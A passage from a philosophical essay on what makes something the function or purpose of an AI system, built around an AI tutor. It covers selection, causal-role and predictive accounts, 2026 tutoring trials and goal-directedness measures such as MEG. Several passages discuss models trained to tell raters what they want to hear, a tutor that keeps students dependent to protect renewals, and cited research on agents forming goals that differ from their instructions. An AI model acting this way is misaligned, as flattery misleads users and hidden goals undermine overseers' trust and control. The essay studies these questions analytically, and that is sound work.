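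A model that has had only pretraining is not an agent by this test. During pretraining, the word it predicts has no effect on which text it gets next, so it can't learn to exploit such effects. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but its training didn't favour words for what they would lead to.

Butlin mentions InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining, but does not judge it separately. The verdict seems to depend on whether one output is the whole reply or a single word. If it is the whole reply, and developers reward single replies to unrelated prompts, the model is like the program with the slot machines, since no reply changes the next prompt. If it is a single word, each word changes the input for the next one, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. Butlin's treatment of translation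 programs favours the first reading, because he counts the whole sentence as the output when a program compares candidate sentences before choosing one.

On Butlin's account, the tutor that Macina and colleagues rewarded for a simulated student's progress is a clearer case of a system with a goal, because each of its messages affected what the student wrote next. Its goal is something like raising the student's score. On this account, a tutor that learned only by imitating transcripts of good teachers would have dispositions with functions but no goal, even if it gave the same hints.

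### Words, truth or approval

A selection history can fit several descriptions of what it selected for. Frogs snap at small, dark, flying things, which in their evolutionary past were generally flies. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) report Jerry Fodor's complaint that if all and only flies were small, dark, flying things, we couldn't use biology to determine whether a frog represents flies or small, dark, flying things. The same problem arises for a language model. The most likely next word in its training text was often also the true one, and human raters often preferred true answers, so we could say that training selected the model to predict words, to say true things or to please raters.

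*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives an example in which the three descriptions differ. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has succeeded if its task is to predict words, but not if its task is to state facts.

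Williams, who has since turned to deployment functions, identifies a system's function by asking which property caused its behaviour to be selected. Snapping at small dark things persisted among frogs because those things were nutritious, so the function of snapping is to catch food. In pretraining, the feedback depends on which word came next. Predicting a false sentence that people commonly write lowers the loss as well as predicting a true one does, so the function of a model with no further training is to predict words.

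In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that predicting words is the model's proximate function, but argue that the model can also have ultimate functions, which are broader things it achieves by predicting words. They find the best evidence in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers by norms such as truthfulness, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. Its predictions are then used as the reward for training the first model. Because the rankings depend partly on the facts, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the first model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements. It can have this function and still make many mistakes, just as a prey animal's alarm system is for detecting predators even if most alarms are false.

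More speculatively, they suggest that pretraining alone could produce ultimate functions in narrow domains. Researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The best way to predict the next move is to learn the rules, so predicting legal moves may have become a function of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein argue similarly that some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the text of a physics book.

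On this view, a model can have the functions of both predicting text and tracking facts, because one can serve the other. The heart contracts in order to pump and pumps in order to deliver oxygen, and a model might keep track of capital cities in order to predict sentences about them. In a model with only pretraining, tracking facts is a means to prediction, so when the two conflict, "Warsaw" remains the right output as Poland's capital for as long as people keep writing it, even if that is false.

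Approval is harder to rule out as what training selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves describe training as teaching models to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear". Williams thinks fine-tuning selects against false answers because they are false, but his own test makes this doubtful. If the raters haven't heard about Kraków, they will mark down a model that gives the correct answer. The reward depends on the raters' opinion, so it follows the facts only as far as the raters know them. The comparison with the frog doesn't help here, because a frog that ate convincing imitations of flies would starve, whereas a model that convinces its raters of something false gets the full reward.

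The selected function therefore depends on the kind of feedback. Training selects for correct algebra when a program checks the tutor's answers against known solutions, and for sounding sincere to raters when they judge whether its encouragement sounds sincere. One tutor can easily have dispositions of both kinds.

Selection also happens outside training. Coelho Mollo and Millière count developers' design choices as selection, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that an AI system's purpose might come from whatever promotes its survival. For a commercial AI tutor, that would be subscriptions. A company that keeps the version with the most renewals may be selecting for flattery, even if no training score measured it.

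Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either stage of training can give a model a function that involves the world. On pretraining, he imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. That model would probably also become good at predicting the next word, so success at prediction doesn't require any connection to the world. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out what Coelho Mollo and Millière say about games, because a list of Othello moves depends on a board and rules that a model could keep track of, which the artificial language lacks.

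Grindrod thinks it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning determined whether a model's states are about the world. The models' impressive abilities come from pretraining, and GPT-3 without fine-tuning did better on a range of tasks than earlier fine-tuned models. This is a reasonable worry about meaning, which is Grindrod's topic, but a weaker one about function, because what a disposition is for depends on why it persisted, not on how much computing went into it. Developers have also put far more effort into reinforcement learning since Grindrod wrote, so "marginal" no longer describes it well.

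### The first zipper and the accidental copy

The selection account has trouble with anything new. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of Gideon Sundback's first zipper, which already had the function of joining two edges of clothing even though it was not a copy of any earlier zipper. Millikan can reply, as with the novel can opener, that the function comes from the inventor's intention.

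Artiga combines the two ideas. In a paradigm case of artefact function, people have reproduced things of that type partly because of a certain effect, and the object is designed, made or used for that effect by someone with control over it. The first zipper meets only the second condition, so it can count as a marginal case.

The objection is weaker for trained models than for zippers. A company's first tutor has no history as a product, but its dispositions do, because training adjusted them a huge number of times before release.

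Study mode is closer to the first zipper, because it involved no new training. Millikan's theory can handle this with relational and adapted functions. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever is behind it, so it is supposed to match even a surface on which no chameleon has ever sat. Fine-tuning similarly favours following instructions in general, so a model newly instructed to withhold answers is supposed to withhold them, even if training never rewarded it for exactly that. Roloff reports that Garson, who prefers a different theory, concedes that functions of this kind might be enough.

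The other objection comes from Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that forms by chance. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the selection account his heart has no function, although it pumps normally. Cappelen and Dever call the related result that his thoughts have no content "arguably bad". Butlin accepts the corresponding result for agency, that Swampman would not be an agent at first. One can defend the result for functions by saying that a thing's function is meant to explain why it is there. We have hearts because hearts pump, but Swampman has his by accident, so its pumping doesn't explain why he has it.

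When a company copies the tutor's parameters to another computer, it does so because of what the original can do, and the copy inherits the original's history. An ordinary copy of a model is therefore not a Swampman. A real Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the tutor's parameters, which will never happen.

Butlin discusses a more realistic case, in which engineers use supervised learning to train one system to imitate another that learned by reinforcement. The imitation might behave exactly like the original, but on his account only the original is an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to the consequences of its actions. Two AI tutors could therefore give the same hints to every student even though only one of them had a goal. A school couldn't tell which one it had by testing it, and would have to ask the company how it trained the model.

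## Function as the effect a model has in a larger system

A school that can't find out how a company trained its tutor can still investigate what the tutor contributes to its lessons. On the causal-role account, the tutor's function is a contribution of this kind. The American philosopher Robert Cummins proposed this account in "Functional Analysis" (1975), where he argued that Wright and others were wrong to think that functions explain why a thing is there. For Cummins, the heart's function helps explain how the body circulates blood, which is a separate question from how animals came to have hearts. The history of medicine gives this view some support. In 1628, William Harvey published evidence that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published a theory of natural selection.

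### Cummins's definition

Cummins starts with a system *s* that has the capacity to do something, ψ, and an analysis *A* that explains how the system does it. Relative to that analysis, the function of a part *x* in *s* is to do φ if and only if:

- *x* is capable of doing φ in *s*.
- *A* appropriately and adequately accounts for the capacity of *s* to do ψ, partly by appealing to the capacity of *x* to do φ in *s*.

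An analysis breaks a capacity down into simpler ones and shows how they combine. Cummins's example is an assembly line, where each worker or machine does one limited task. An account of who does what, and in which order, explains how the whole line can make a finished product.

In the tutor example, let *s* be an algebra class, including its teacher, and let ψ be teaching students to solve equations unaided. The analysis might be that the teacher explains a method, students try problems, the tutor answers each wrong step with a hint, and the teacher then goes over whatever most of the class got wrong. Relative to this analysis, the tutor's function is to give hints.

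A function of this kind doesn't have to be planned or selected for. Suppose the class works because the tutor keeps the quicker students busy while the teacher helps the others. Keeping the quicker students busy is then one of the tutor's functions, even if neither the company nor the teacher has noticed. Swampman's heart, which had no function on the selection account, has one on this account because it pumps blood around his body.

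The tutor's function depends on which system's capacity we are analysing. If we are analysing the school's capacity to report to parents, the tutor's function may be to record which problems each student attempted. If we are analysing the company's capacity to make money, it may be to keep families subscribed.

### Treating the model as one part

Cummins's method is best known for explaining a mind or an organism by its parts. Mechanistic decomposition has the same form, with the model as the system and its circuits as the parts. But the definition doesn't limit the size of *x*, so the model can also be one part of a larger system. The philosopher Carl Craver calls an explanation "contextual" if it places a thing in a larger mechanism, and "constitutive" if it describes the thing's own parts. A contextual explanation of a trained model needs a detailed account of the surroundings, but it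 can describe the model by its outputs alone.

Spam filters are a standard example, which *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* also uses. A mail service has the capacity to give people a usable inbox. Its servers accept messages, the filter scores them, high-scoring messages go to a junk folder, and users retrieve any that don't belong there. In this analysis, the filter only has to score junk higher than other mail most of the time, so it could be a neural network or a list of banned words.

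A model's surroundings can also determine whether its capacity contributes anything. Suppose a model in a clinic ranks chest X-rays by urgency, and a radiologist reads them in that order. The model's function, relative to the clinic's capacity to treat urgent cases quickly, is to move those cases to the front of the queue. When there is no queue, the model ranks scans just as accurately but doesn't affect how soon anyone is treated, and a complete description of the network's circuits wouldn't reveal this difference.

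Engineers draw a related distinction. Vermaas describes how the AI researchers Chandrasekaran and Josephson separate device-centred functions from environment-centred ones. A device-centred function is an intended behaviour, much as in Stone and Wood's sense, and an environment-centred function is a desired effect on things outside the device, which is close to Lind's sense. Chandrasekaran and Josephson treat both as constraints on the device's behaviour, because the outside effect also requires the device to behave in certain ways, given how people deploy it.

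The tutor's device-centred function is to answer a wrong step with a hint, and its environment-centred function is for students to solve such problems on their own later. Both depend on what somebody wants, unlike Cummins's causal-role functions. A tutor that makes students worse at algebra still has the environment-centred function of improving their algebra if people want that from it. It doesn't have the causal-role function of improving their algebra, because there is no improvement for an analysis to explain.

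### Measuring the effect

Finding out whether the tutor contributes to learning requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Each student has two possible test scores, one with the tutor and one without, but nobody can observe both. Researchers therefore assign students, classes or teachers at random, which makes the two groups alike on average apart from the tutor. They can then estimate the average effect:

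effect = average outcome with the model − average outcome without it

They usually divide the difference in average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, to compare results from different tests. If students with the tutor average 54 points, students without it average 50, and the standard deviation is 16, the effect is 4 / 16 = 0.25 SD.

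Without random assignment, the comparison can mislead. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics practice site with an AI tutor, among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. The more frequent users may have been more motivated, in which case they might have done better anyway.

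Trials usually randomise access to the tool and can't force anyone to use it, so the averages include students who never open it. Dividing the effect of access by the share of students who used the tool gives a rough estimate of the effect of using it. This assumes that access changes results only through use, which can be badly wrong.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI systems that their makers or schools intended to support learning. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announces the results of a trial of the Guided Learning feature in Google's Gemini chatbot, and *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) gives the details. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice site. *The Effects of Course-Integrated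 AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

| | Google and Fab AI | Oreopoulos and Low | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, grades 7 and 8 | Students in remedial mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates and their 30 instructors |
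| Unit of random assignment | Classrooms within each school and grade | Grades within each school | Instructors of the same or similar courses |
| With the model | Gemini in two of four weekly mathematics lessons, for eight weeks | Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial sessions, over two school years | A GPT-4o assistant on the course website, for one semester |
| Without it | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other practice software | Usual teaching |
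| Effect | +0.26 SD in mathematics | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in mathematics per school year | −0.37 SD in final grades between sections of the same course |

The estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. The 95% confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. In Maryland, the estimate across all courses was −0.29 SD, not significant at the 5% level. The larger estimate amounts to 4.12 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI la facultate*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech.ro.

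Part of the difference between the results probably comes from the setting in which the tutors were used. In the Sierra Leone lessons, teachers set the objectives and wrote the opening prompts for Gemini. Students then worked in pairs, one typing while the other took notes, and a class discussion followed. Students were meant to use Gemini for 12 hours, and 69% reached that total. Guiding questions appeared in 76.4% of Gemini's messages, and direct solutions in only 2.1%.

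Google and Fab AI describe the teachers' contribution as no less essential than Gemini's, and they treat the whole arrangement as what they tested. That is a causal-role analysis of a classroom, but the trial does not test each step. The control classes had no tablets and no planned pair work with them, so some of the gain might have come from the tablets or the pair work. Because students shared devices, the researchers also couldn't link particular conversations to particular test scores. The guiding questions are a plausible cause of the gain, but the trial can't show how much they contributed.

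Such an analysis depends little on the model's internals. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial. The parameters changed, but the analysis of the lesson can stay the same as long as the new model also responds with useful questions.

In Tennessee, Khanmigo withheld answers and asked guiding questions, as its designers intended, but students mostly did not use it. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but this had no detectable effect on how often students messaged it.

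The gains were about the size that Khan Academy practice seems to produce without AI. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that structured practice probably produced them, though they can't rule out some contribution from the tutor. Their trial compares two whole programmes, and in 14 of the 18 schools the control sessions also used practice software. A trial in the same district, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, comes closer to isolating the AI's effect. It randomly assigned more than 6,000 students to practice software with or without AI help. Students with AI help attempted fewer questions but got a larger share of them right.

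The Maryland result is the hardest to explain. The university had expected students to use the assistant for practice quizzes and feedback, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). Instead, 73.8% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The assistant may have harmed learning by giving out answers, but education professor Brendan Bartanen points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and that just two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of term. He thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings on these grounds alone.

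A calculation supports his scepticism about the obvious explanation. In Sierra Leone, dividing 0.258 by 0.69 gives about 0.37 SD, close to the 0.38 that Google and Fab AI estimate for completing the planned hours. In Maryland, dividing −0.37 by 0.15 gives about −2.5 SD, enough to move a typical student into the bottom 1% of the class. A study assistant is unlikely to have such a large effect, particularly when about 40% of its users had only one session.

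The loss must therefore be partly due to chance, or to something other than students' conversations with the assistant. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, suggests that giving students access may have signalled that AI was acceptable, which led them to use other chatbots. This would fit the finding that recorded participation on the course website fell by 0.90 SD. If Rice is right, the announcement of access affected grades more than the model's replies did, and an assistant that stopped working on the first day might have had much the same effect.

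Despite these doubts, the trials show that a tutor's purpose is weak evidence of its effect. The difference in effect does not come simply from testing schoolchildren in one case and undergraduates in another. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD, measured mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes.

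### Too many functions and no malfunctions

Critics of Cummins's definition think it counts far too many effects as functions. The heart's thump contributes to the body's capacity to make a throbbing noise, so the thump seems to have the function of producing that noise. Millikan's example is the water cycle, in which clouds would have the function of making the rain that fills the rivers.

Cummins discussed the circulatory system's noise and replied that some analyses aren't worth giving. An analysis explains more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and the parts have to work together in a complex way. Circulation meets this standard, since pumps and valves are nothing like a body that delivers oxygen to every cell, while the body's noise is only the sum of its parts' noises. The standard is a matter of degree, so it doesn't sharply separate functions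 from other effects. But it does explain why we would find it pointless to say that the Maryland assistant had the function of reducing website visits.

The reply is less helpful with harmful effects that take some organisation to produce. A company might keep its subscribers by combining flattering replies, well-timed reminders and a tutor that always leaves students needing some help to finish. An analysis of how the company does this could be as informative as any in physiology, and it would give the tutor the function of keeping students dependent. Defenders of the causal-role account can accept this, because for them a function is part of an explanation and implies no approval. But calling an effect the tutor's function then suggests less strongly than usual that the tutor is *supposed* to produce it.

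This leads to the objection that, on the causal-role account, a part can't malfunction. Under Cummins's first condition, a part has a function only if it can perform it. A tutor that has lost the capacity to give hints no longer has the function of giving them, so it isn't malfunctioning when it gives none. The selection account avoids this problem because a deformed heart keeps the function it inherited.

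Godfrey-Smith replies that the causal-role account can compare a part with others of its kind. If a particular heart can't do what other hearts do to keep blood circulating, it is malfunctioning, whatever its history. This works reasonably well for a tutor that gives no hints in one school because of a bad connection but gives them everywhere else. It works less well for a defect in the parameters, since every copy of the model will have it and there may be no healthy copy for comparison. One could compare the model with an earlier version, a rival product or a human tutor, but the analysis of the classroom doesn't specify which. People would probably choose the comparison that reflects what they want from the tutor, which brings back the environment-centred function.

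### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British management theorist Stafford Beer went further than Cummins with his dictum that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisations. In a 2001 speech he recommended the dictum as a better starting point for understanding a system than anyone's good intentions. He also thought it pointless to say that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

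Taken literally, Beer's dictum makes every effect of a system one of its purposes. If the trial is right, lowering grades would then be a purpose of the Maryland assistant. Cummins would allow only that the assistant had some role in lowering grades, relative to an analysis of how grades fell.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticised the literal reading in an April 2025 post called "Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does". By this reasoning, he wrote, the purpose of a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients would be to cure two-thirds of them, and the purpose of the Ukrainian army would be to be stuck in a stalemate with Russia. A system's results depend on the obstacles it faces as well as on people's aims, and they include side effects such as the exhaust from a city's buses.

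Many readers defended Beer, and Alexander collected some of their comments in a follow-up post. The more persuasive defence treats the dictum as a rule of thumb about persistent results. If an organisation keeps producing the same bad outcome, and the people in charge know about it and could change it, we should stop accepting their account of what the organisation is for. This rule seems sensible, and it doesn't apply to the hospital, whose doctors would cure the remaining third of patients if they could.

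However, this defence gives up the literal dictum, because the purpose now depends on what people knew and whether they had an alternative, not on the effect alone. If a company learns that its tutor lowers test scores but raises renewals, and leaves the tutor unchanged, its inaction is evidence of what the managers want. It also suggests that the company keeps the tutor because of the renewals. That evidence is relevant on both the intentional and selection accounts, neither of which implies that every effect is a purpose.

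By this standard, lowering grades is not the Maryland assistant's purpose. The university ran the trial before deciding whether to offer the assistant to every instructor, and it has sent the findings and some guidance to the instructors of the forty courses that now have it. If those courses still have lower grades in a few years, and the university has changed nothing, Beer's defenders will have a better case.

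## Purpose as the best prediction of behaviour

An AI tutor's effect in one school may be an accident of how that school uses it. That is less likely if the tutor keeps steering very different students towards the same result, and changes its approach whenever they do something unexpected. Some scientists and philosophers have treated this kind of steering as the mark of purpose. Under the predictive account, which extends this idea, a system aims at whatever goal best predicts its behaviour.

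### Reaching the same end by different routes

Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay on purpose in general. It proposes studying an object only by its outputs and their relation to its inputs, ignoring its internal structure. The essay calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

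A machine can be designed for a purpose and still not behave purposefully in this sense. A clock has no final condition towards which it moves, whereas a target-seeking torpedo does. The torpedo steers by negative feedback, using signals from the target to detect how far off course it is and turning to reduce the error. A frog striking at a fly moves too fast to correct itself on the way, so it relies on signals it received beforehand. By this standard, a printed sheet of hints is like the clock, whatever its author wanted, while a tutor that reads each new attempt and adjusts its next hint is more like the torpedo.

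The American philosopher Ernest Nagel made the criteria more exact. A goal-directed system shows plasticity, meaning that it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence, meaning that it compensates for disturbances. A system is goal-directed if, when a change in one part would otherwise take it out of its goal state, other parts change to keep it there or bring it back. For example, the governor of a steam engine lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), the knee-jerk reflex isn't goal-directed because it lacks persistence.

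A ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom after a push, though hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel excluded the ball by requiring that the variables be able to change independently. The governor's arms can spin at any speed if someone disconnects it from the engine, but the laws of motion tie the ball's displacement to the force that returns it. One could also accept that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree, since it recovers from only a few kinds of disturbance.

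Failure is a bigger problem for these criteria. A tutor might adapt its hints in every possible way for a class too tired to learn anything. It seems to be aiming at something it never achieves, and we would miss this if we identified its goal with the state it keeps reaching. Nagel also doubted that there is always an objective difference between systems that have goals and systems that don't. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, he recalls that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed. He suggests that the same system may often count as goal-directed or not, depending on the analyst's perspective and assumptions.

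### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the observer's perspective part of the account. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes the three strategies, or stances, that Dennett thinks we can use to predict what something will do:

- From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of the thing's physical make-up. This works in principle for everything but is usually far too laborious.
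- From the design stance, we ignore most of the physics and use our knowledge of how the thing's design is supposed to work. To predict what a chainsaw will do, we would look at a diagram of its moving parts.
- From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it wants, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given both.

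Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. To predict its next move, it is much easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and the position and wants to win than to calculate the flow of electrons through its circuits or follow the millions of lines of code that run after each move. An opponent can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect the computer to play one of the top four, though this prediction can be wrong.

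The stance also helps predict the tutor's behaviour. Suppose a student asks for the solution in the form of a poem. The company's written instructions may not mention poems, so the design stance gives no clear prediction. Someone who assumes the tutor wants students to find the next step themselves will expect it to refuse, or to write a poem containing only a hint.

Dennett calls anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict in this way an intentional system, and he holds that it needs nothing more to have beliefs and goals. He sees little point in asking whether a chess computer has them literally or only metaphorically. On this view, if the best way to predict the tutor is to assume that it wants to please students, then it aims to please students, whatever its designers intended. It also follows that two tutors that would behave the same way in every possible situation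 have the same goals. Butlin would disagree if only one of them had learned from the consequences of its actions. Other critics object that even a giant table of stored replies could pass for an agent.

### Judging a decision by its reasons

Zerilli uses the intentional stance to defend the common practice of explaining a neural network's decision with a simplified model of the network. Critics complain that such explanations are neither complete nor faithful to what the network computes. Zerilli replies that an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it gives something like the beliefs and desires behind the decision, and tracks the system's behaviour well enough that we could use it to predict outputs significantly better than chance, even for new inputs.

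Zerilli argues partly from how we explain people's decisions. When a town council bans tall buildings, we could in theory scan the members' brains during the debate, but we settle for hearing that they believed the ban was necessary to protect local recreational facilities. If a machine takes over such a decision, Zerilli thinks we should by default accept the same kind of explanation, particularly since a human brain is no easier to follow than a neural network.

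He also defends the two requirements on their own merits. A brief statement of reasons lets the person affected understand the decision. Prediction then tests whether those reasons actually led to the decision, because if they did, they should lead to the same result again. Prediction without reasons would not be enough, since someone could simulate an agent perfectly and still not understand why it acted.

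A well-known image classifier was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, but its training pictures of wolves generally had snow in the background, and researchers found that it relied on the snow. We can explain its decisions by attributing to it the belief that snow indicates a wolf. This explanation is enough to reject the decisions as unjustified, even if nobody knows which parameters were responsible. Similarly, a prisoner who learned that a risk-scoring network treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of danger would have grounds to challenge the score in court.

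Beliefs provide nearly all of the explanation in these examples. Zerilli concedes that the goals of such networks are rather trivial, because saying that a risk-scoring network wants to assign risk scores is close to saying that it wants to do what it does. His argument therefore supports explaining a model by its reasons more than by its purpose. The purpose of an AI tutor is more informative, because the tutor can pursue the same end through many different messages.

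Zerilli accepts that some questions require a deeper explanation. Suppose a medical system predicts that patients with asthma will recover from pneumonia unusually well. The prediction may be accurate, but only because doctors treat these patients more aggressively, and a reviewer who doesn't know this can't tell whether to follow the system's advice. When nobody knows of such a factor, even a fairly full account of the system may not settle whether its advice is sound. Engineers who want to repair or control a system also need to know how it works. Zerilli suggests that the simpler a system is, the deeper the explanation we should expect, because its output may barely count as a decision.

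Zerilli gives the example of a risk-scoring model that receives no information about race but uses criminal history and age, which correlate with it. An explanation that cited race could predict the model's scores accurately. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real correlation. That is harder to accept when a court has to decide whether the model used race, because accurate predictions aren't enough to answer that question.

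Zerilli also assumes that these systems have no ulterior motives, so we can safely take their official goal to be their actual one. This was reasonable for the networks he had in mind, but it is less safe for agents built on language models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites research in which such agents formed goals that differed from their instructions.

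### Comparing an agent with a device

If the intentional stance is justified by its predictions, we should be able to compare those predictions with those of the alternatives. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation, though they left out the design stance. They describe a system either as a device, by stating how its outputs depend on its inputs, or as an agent, by stating a goal and assuming that the system mostly does what best achieves it.

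A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

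To make the comparison exact, let *A* be the probability of the observed behaviour according to the agent descriptions, averaged over all of them and weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Let *B* be the same for the device descriptions. If an observer starts with even odds, then after watching the system

probability that it is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle has one of the balloons as its goal and may make some wrong moves. In the device descriptions, each move depends on the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. The odds below follow from the probabilities in their paper.

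| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route counts as stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was harder to reach and the triangle had many more opportunities to go elsewhere. The random path fits both descriptions badly, and is classified as a device only because the calculation has no third option.

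In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. We can compare the descriptions by −ln *p*, the same measure of bad prediction that pretraining uses. The device description scored 64.5, and an agent with one fixed goal did worse, at 92.1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description scored 30.3, better than the device description. The triangle's path was the same each time, so the conclusion depended on which agents the observer considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as subjective.

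### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats having a goal as a matter of degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than random guessing we can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a given goal. The paper states the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

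A goal alone doesn't predict much, because an agent can be good or bad at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average level of utility that the system could reach. For each level, they take the most random way of choosing that reaches it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its degree of success. MEG is the score of whichever prediction fits best:

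MEG(π, U) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( ln q(D | Pa_D) − ln (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the system's policy, meaning the probability with which it makes each choice in each situation.
- U is the utility function under test.
- D is a decision, and Σ_D adds up the results for all the decisions.
- Pa_D is whatever directly influences the decision, such as the student's last answer.
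- q is one of the most-random policies just described, and q(D | Pa_D) is the probability it gives to the choice that the system made.
- |dom(D)| is the number of options, so 1 / |dom(D)| is the probability that a random guess gives to each.
- E_π is the average over the system's own behaviour.
- max_q selects the q that predicts this behaviour best.

For a single decision, each q gives an option a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β increases it chooses the best option more often.

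Suppose the tutor has to choose between two practice problems. One will teach the student a missing step, which has utility 1, and the other won't, which has utility −1. If the tutor picks the useful problem 90% of the time, the best prediction also gives that problem a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The average logarithm is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33

A random guess gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the score is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A tutor that picks the useful problem half the time scores zero, and one that always picks it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

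Now suppose the tutor picks the useless problem 90% of the time. With β = −ln 3, the prediction gives the useless problem a probability of 0.9, and the score is again 0.37. A high score therefore shows that student learning helps to predict the tutor's choices, but not whether the tutor promotes learning or prevents it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this suits a measure of how unlikely it is that the system's performance is accidental. Using MEG to identify a tutor's purpose, however, requires a change they suggest, which is to make the score negative when the system does worse than random choice would.

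The score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one choice between two options to 6.9 for ten such choices, so we can't directly compare scores from tasks of different lengths.

When nobody knows which goal to test, a program can search a whole class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. Suppose a commercial tutor's choices are connected with subscription renewals only through student satisfaction. A result proved by MacDermott and colleagues implies that the tutor's score for satisfaction must then be at least as high as its score for renewals. A high score for satisfaction therefore does not show whether satisfaction is the tutor's final goal or only a means to renewals.

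### Experiments with the measure

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top edge between them. The agent loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching the goal and loses 10 for falling off the cliff. On 30% of moves, wind blows the agent one square further towards the cliff.

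In one experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and measured the best policy for each size:

| Length of the goal, in squares | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
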